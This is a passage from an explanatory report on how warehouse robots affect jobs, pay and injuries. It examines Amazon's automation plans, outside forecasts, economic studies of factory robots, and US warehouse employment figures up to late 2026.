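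A survey of warehouses could show how widely robots have spread. Asking what share of cases or items robots handle is more useful than asking only whether a site has any robots, which would count a building with two robotic carts the same as one with a thousand shelf-carrying robots. Even at Amazon, newer machines such as Proteus work at only a small share of sites.

### Amazon's plans for 2027 and 2033

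Fortune (2025) summarises the main figures from internal Amazon documents on automation, which The New York Times reported on in October 2025. Amazon's automation team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. The long-term goal was to automate 75% of operations.

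World Trade Scanner's *Amazon Plans to Replace 160,000 Jobs with in Workforce of 1.2mn Robots* adds that Amazon would avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033, while sales volumes doubled. The plan therefore doesn't require it to dismiss 600,000 workers. Executives told the board they hoped to continue to avoid adding to the US workforce of about 1.2 million.

If the workforce stays at 1.2 million instead of growing to 1.8 million, robots reduce the number of people needed by a third. This can be consistent with automating 75% of operations. If the 75% refers to items handled and the number of items doubles, people would still handle 2 × 25% = 50% of today's volume. Others would maintain the robots and deal with faults, and Amazon also employs many people outside its warehouses.

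Saving 30 cents on each of 14 billion items would save Amazon $4.2 billion a year, while employing 160,000 full-time workers at $26 an hour would cost about $8.7 billion a year. The 30 cents may therefore be what remains after paying for the robots, or an average over years in which Amazon has avoided fewer than 160,000 hires.

The prototype for these plans is a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which EMARKETER's *Amazon reportedly plans to replace 500,000 jobs with robots* calls the flagship of a new generation of ultra-fast delivery centres. Amazon has estimated a 25% productivity gain for this type of site, which means 20% fewer hours of work for the same output. To need a third fewer people, Amazon would have to raise output per worker by 50%, averaged across old and new buildings, which is twice the estimated gain at Shreveport.

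Amazon called the report "wrong" and "incomplete", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon denies that it plans to replace 600,000 workers with robots* (2025). In November 2025, Fortune asked an Amazon representative about a highly automated warehouse, and he insisted that it could still have a thousand or more employees. He argued that robots would let each site process more orders, which would give people more errors to fix and more robots to maintain.

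His answer doesn't really contradict the documents. Amazon's warehouses have often employed more than 2,000 people, so a site with a thousand could have lost half its staff or more. The documents are decent evidence of what Amazon's automation team wanted, but they don't show that the company will achieve it. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Mulls Plan to Automate 600K Warehouse Jobs* notes that the documents covered how to handle the reaction in affected communities, so the team evidently took the plans seriously.

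Amazon's record is mixed. It has installed a million robots, most of them for carrying, but its boxing machines spread slowly in Europe, it dropped Blue Jay, and Vulcan is not yet in wide use. Avoiding 160,000 hires by the end of 2027 therefore looks ambitious unless most of the reduction comes from machines that already work well.

### Forecasts from outside Amazon

Other forecasts differ in their predictions and methods. AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026) reports a forecast by the market research firm Berg Insight. DIGITIMES's *UBTech CEO says robots will take over most physical jobs* (2026) reports the expectations of Jian Zhou, the founder and CEO of the Chinese humanoid maker UBTech.

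| Forecaster | Basis | Horizon | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Past price trend, with wages and jobs held fixed | About 2066 | Robots are cheaper for 10% of task time |
| Berg Insight | Market research | 2040 | 26 million humanoids shipped a year |
| Jian Zhou | His own expectation, citing labour shortages and rising costs in China | About 2046 | Humanoids gradually take over most physical and repetitive work |

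Berg Insight's forecast requires very fast growth. If manufacturers shipped 100,000 humanoids in 2025, shipments would have to grow by about 45% a year for 15 years to reach 26 million, which is more than forty times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. Consumer products have grown this fast, but nobody had to fit them into a building and its software. Even if shipments reach 26 million, many of the robots might go to homes or shops.

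Zhou's forecast is compatible with the 2% trend in what robots can do, since robots can already do most physical work in some setting. But it requires humanoids to become cheaper than people for most physical work within 20 years. If Anthropic's price trend continues, robots will be cheaper for less than a tenth of all work by then. Zhou also sells humanoids, so his forecast is weak evidence on its own.

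The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead from each industry's expected output and the mix of occupations the industry needs. If people order many more parcels, the projected number of warehouse workers can rise even while robots take over some of their tasks. These projections are useful for someone choosing a career, but they don't measure how quickly robots improve.

None of the forecasts has reached its target date, so nobody can check them directly yet. But most of the jobs once expected to move abroad kept growing, which is a useful warning. Forecasts based on what is technically possible tend to leave out many of the reasons firms wait.

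### Where growth may stall

Amazon expects people to keep dealing with unusual cases and errors, which are common when goods vary. Its storing and picking robots can handle about 75% of the types of items it stocks. Installing more robots won't raise this share, because the remaining items have features that robots still handle badly, such as softness or clear packaging. Installation could therefore continue for years and then level off well before robots can handle every type of item, unless the robots improve.

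About two-thirds of the work that robots can do requires a setting built for them, and older buildings slow the automation of this work. A company can design a new site like Shreveport around its machines, but it may have to close part of an old one to rebuild it. If an owner replaces one warehouse in thirty each year, replacing a third of them takes ten years. Robots that can work in ordinary aisles would avoid this delay, so progress on them matters more to owners of old buildings than a lower price for machines that need a closed floor.

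Seasonal peaks would limit how much work robots take over, even if robots could do every task. Suppose a warehouse needs 100 workers for ten months and 200 for the two months before Christmas. Robots that replace the first 100 workers can do 1,200 of the year's 1,400 worker-months, or 86%. The other 14% stays with temporary staff, because robots used only two months a year cost far more per hour of work. Renting extra robots for the season would help only if suppliers had customers for them in the other ten months, but most warehouses peak at the same time.

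Lower robot prices will help small sites less than large ones, because they barely reduce the cost of integration. Small firms will probably automate later than large ones, and start with robots they can rent and set up themselves. RethinkX, a think tank that expects robots to spread quickly, thinks industries with high labour costs and staff shortages will adopt them soonest. A small warehouse that can't find workers for its night shift might therefore buy a robot before a larger warehouse with plenty of applicants does.

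RethinkX expects unpredictable surroundings and heavy regulation to hold back automation longest. Warehouses face fewer of these obstacles than hospitals, but safety still limits where robots can work. GXO's humanoids work in a separate area, and Amazon keeps most staff away from its fastest carrying robots. Removing the barriers between people and robots would save floor space, but the robots might then have to slow down whenever someone came near.

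Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoids that make beds and serve coffee in a care home in 2036, and write that this "will remain a fiction without robotics safety." Safety is also necessary for a person and a robot to share a packing bench. It is harder to establish for a robot that plans its own movements than for a fixed machine, because nobody can list in advance everything the robot might do. A software update that makes it better at packing may also change how it moves around people, so a careful owner would retest it.

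## What automation has done to warehouse jobs, pay and safety

Anthropic compared jobs over the past 50 years and found that wages and employment fell more in those that were more exposed to robots. Warehouse jobs are highly exposed, yet American warehouses employ far more people than they did in 2020. The effect of robots on employment evidently depends on other things too, especially how much people order.

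### What the 50-year comparison can't prove

Exposure and decline went together, but the comparison doesn't show that robots caused the decline, because exposed jobs also differ from others in ways that were bad for workers in those decades. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, the jobs with the lowest educational requirements average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for robot exposure, and the jobs with the highest requirements average 1.22 below it. The link with pay is weaker, with the lowest-paid jobs 0.23 above the mean and the highest-paid 0.65 below.

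Less educated workers lost ground for several reasons. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, describes how US wage inequality grew from 1980 to about 2015, as demand for college graduates rose strongly while their supply grew more slowly than before. He says immigration, trade, unions and minimum wages also affect pay. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames government policy for giving employers too much power, and argues that technology had little to do with slow wage growth. On either account, jobs exposed to automation would probably have done badly even with fewer robots.

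*The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) compares occupations within the same manufacturing industry from 1980 to 2010, adjusting for education and for how easily the work could move abroad. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of robot exposure is associated with a 2% to 4% decline in wages. The occupation's share of its industry's jobs also falls, apparently by 9% to 18% (the paper prints the range as "-9 and 18%").

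The general decline of manufacturing can't explain these results, and schooling probably explains only part of them. But the comparison may still mix the effect of robots with that of other machines that firms bought for the same jobs. The wage effect is also fairly small, and would be 37 to 74 cents an hour for a hand mover earning the median wage of $18.38.

### The dispute over factory robots

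Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, tried to isolate the effect of industrial robots by comparing American commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work. They didn't simply count the robots in each area, because a booming town might buy more of them. Instead, they combined each area's mix of industries with the spread of robots in those industries generally. In simplified form, the exposure of area c is

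$$E_c = \sum_i s_{ci}\, r_i$$

where s is the share of the area's workers in industry i and r the number of robots that industry added per thousand workers. Suppose car makers added 50 and nobody else added any. A town with 20% of its workers in car factories would have an exposure of 10, and a town with 2% an exposure of 1.

Employment and wages fell more in areas more exposed to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Robohub's *study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* reports their result as 3.3 jobs lost per robot between 1993 and 2007. The two figures are consistent if 60% of people work, because a thousand workers then come from a population of about 1,670, and 0.2% of that is 3.3 people. The areas most exposed after 1990 had shown no unusual trend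 before then, which makes it less likely that they were already declining for some other reason.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels reached a more positive conclusion in *Robots at Work* (2018). They compared industries in 17 countries over the same years and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to yearly growth in output per hour. Prices fell, and total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of the work shrank.

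Economists still disagree about the totals, and Anthropic describes research on industrial robots as reaching "opposing conclusions". Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of countries, since Acemoglu and Restrepo studied only the United States. But both pairs of economists found that some workers lose.

In *Robots and Workers* (2025), Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen used data on Dutch employers and their employees from 2009 to 2020. Workers whose tasks a robot could take over, such as blue-collar workers with routine jobs, earned less and were less likely to be employed after robots arrived. The gains went to workers whom the robots affected only indirectly. In a warehouse, the first group would presumably include many pickers and packers, and the second might include technicians and planners.

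The effect of robots on a worker's job also depends on the employer. Robohub describes another study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, on French industry from 2010 to 2015. Firms that were quick to adopt robots became more productive and hired more people, while their competitors fell behind and cut jobs. Total employment fell. A robot maker can therefore be right that its customers are hiring, even if robots are reducing jobs across the industry.

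Estimates of jobs lost per factory robot can't be applied directly to warehouses. At 3.3 jobs each, Amazon's million robots would have eliminated 3.3 million jobs, far more than the whole American warehousing industry has. A robot that carries shelves takes over only the picker's walking, while a welding arm can take over most of a welder's main task. Online shopping also created warehouse work that hardly existed before, because supermarket shoppers pick and pack their own goods. The Dutch pattern of winners and losers probably applies to warehouses better than any number of jobs per robot.

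### When output per worker doubles

Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers who each handle 100 orders a day. If robots double each worker's output to 200 orders a day, the warehouse then needs one worker for every 200 daily orders.

| Orders a day after the robots arrive | Workers needed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no growth) | 50 | −50% |
| 15,000 | 75 | −25% |
| 20,000 | 100 | None |
| 30,000 | 150 | +50% |

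If automation doubles the number of orders each worker can handle, employment holds steady only if orders double too, and lower prices are unlikely to achieve that. If warehouse labour makes up 10% of what customers pay, halving the labour needed per order cuts the price by 5% at most. If each 1% off the price brings in 2% more orders, orders rise by about 10%, and a warehouse that had 100 workers needs 55. The rest of the growth has to come from elsewhere, such as shoppers who switch from stores to websites or customers who leave a slower competitor, whose warehouse may then lose jobs.

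### Warehouse employment since the pandemic

Warehouses hired quickly as online orders surged in the pandemic. Kingston (2020), in *News Alert*, reported 1,304,900 American warehouse jobs in November 2020, up 64,500 in two months. In October 2026 there were 1,839,200, about 40% more, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage (CES4349300001)* (2026). The bureau revises its figures after first publishing them, but the increase is far too large for revisions to explain easily. Amazon was adding hundreds of thousands of robots in the same years.

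More recently, employment has fallen. The table shows the change from a year earlier, using data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage (CEU4349300001)* (2026).

| Month | Change in warehouse jobs from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | −14,800 |
| October 2025 | −27,700 |
| November 2025 | −41,900 |
| December 2025 | −49,300 |
| January 2026 | −55,000 |

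The loss in January was about 3% of the industry's jobs. By the summer, employment was almost flat, with 1,838,500 jobs in July and 700 more in October.

The wider economy doesn't explain this decline well. Transport Topics' *Transportation Jobs Fall as Broader Labor Market Cools* (2025) reports that transportation and warehousing lost 78,000 jobs between February and November 2025, while health care and professional services kept hiring. The loss had reached 105,000 by April 2026, although the sector added jobs that month, according to Industrial Supply Magazine's *Transportation, warehousing employment down 105,000 jobs in April* (2026).

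Robots alone don't explain the job losses well either. Firms install them site by site over several years, but the yearly loss almost quadrupled in four months and employment was flat by the summer. Courier companies also cut jobs, though robots have taken over very little of the delivery work. A pattern like this would also appear if firms had hired too many people in the pandemic or expected fewer parcels. Some of the loss around Christmas may also have come from warehouses choosing to hire fewer temporary staff.

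Employment figures alone can't show how much robots have affected warehouse jobs. A 3% fall in jobs could mean that orders fell by 3% and nothing else changed, or that orders rose by 5% and output per worker by about 8%, in which case robots may have had a large effect. To tell these apart, we would need to compare orders per hour of work at sites with and without new robots.

Warehouse job figures for the next few months may be even harder to interpret, because weak hiring in general could be part of the reason for any cuts this winter. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected American employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. Unemployment still fell to 4%.

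Pay has not fallen along with employment, at least at Amazon, the largest user of warehouse robots. The company reported average hourly pay of about $20.50 for its American warehouse and transport workers in September 2023 and more than $23 two years later, a rise of about 12%, or roughly twice the increase in consumer prices. This doesn't show that robots raise pay, because Amazon also has to compete for staff. But wages can evidently rise while a company automates, even if it then needs fewer workers.

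### Fewer people per parcel, and more technicians

In *Amazon Is on the Cusp of Using More Robots Than Humans in Its Warehouses* (2025), The Wall Street Journal calculated that Amazon had an average of about 670 employees per facility in 2024, the lowest in 16 years. Robots probably contributed, but so did the many small delivery stations Amazon opened, which need fewer people than a large warehouse.

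Robots also create maintenance jobs. Amazon says its newest type of warehouse needs 30% more staff in maintenance and engineering, but these teams are small, so the increase adds few jobs. For example, an older site might have 2,000 employees, including 100 technicians. If the new design needed 20% fewer hours of work for the same output, the site would have 1,600 employees, including 130 technicians. It would gain 30 technical jobs and lose 430 others. Few of the workers in those 430 jobs could take the new ones without training.

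For the pickers who remain, the work becomes faster and more repetitive. Will Evans of the investigative outlet Reveal reported in *How Amazon hid its safety crisis* (2020) that pickers were expected to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in those with robots. Eliminating all the walking and searching would raise output by a factor of 3.3 at most, so pickers would also have to do the remaining work about 20% faster to reach 400, unless the items were easier to handle. Over ten hours, they would reach for an item 4,000 times instead of 1,000, without the walks that used to rest their arms.

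### Injuries at sites with robots

Robots can prevent injuries by taking over heavy lifting and climbing, but they can also cause them by speeding up the remaining work. Evans obtained Amazon's internal injury records for 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019. Among warehouses of the most common type, the serious injury rate was more than 50% higher at those with robots than at those without. Amazon disputed his conclusions, and has attributed its high injury rates to thorough record-keeping and caution about letting injured people return to work. Those practices might explain why Amazon's rates are higher than other companies', but are unlikely to explain why its warehouses with robots have higher rates than those without.

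Amazon's later figures show the opposite. It says that in 2022, sites with robots had 15% fewer recordable injuries per hour worked than its other sites, and 18% fewer injuries that led to time off. Conditions may have improved since 2019, but the company chose which comparison to publish. Sites with robots also differ from the others in size, age and the goods they handle, which weakens both this comparison and the earlier one.

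*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, may explain part of the conflict. They found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries. We would expect this if robots take over the most dangerous movements and leave people with repetitive ones. Together, these changes reduce total injuries only if severe ones made up more than about two-thirds of the total to begin with. A single rate for all injuries can therefore hide a fall in severe injuries, a rise in non-severe ones, or both.

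The pace of work is partly a management decision. According to a 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, led by Bernie Sanders, an internal Amazon team found a link between speed and injuries and proposed easing the pressure on workers, but the company didn't adopt the proposals. Amazon replied that a second team had found the analysis flawed, and called the Senate report wrong and out of date.

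Injuries per worker can also rise while total injuries fall. If output per worker doubles with robots and each worker's risk goes up by 50%, half as many people can handle the same number of parcels, with 25% fewer injuries in total. Warehouse owners should therefore track injuries per hour worked as well as per parcel, and could use some of the time the robots save to slow the pace or rotate people between tasks.
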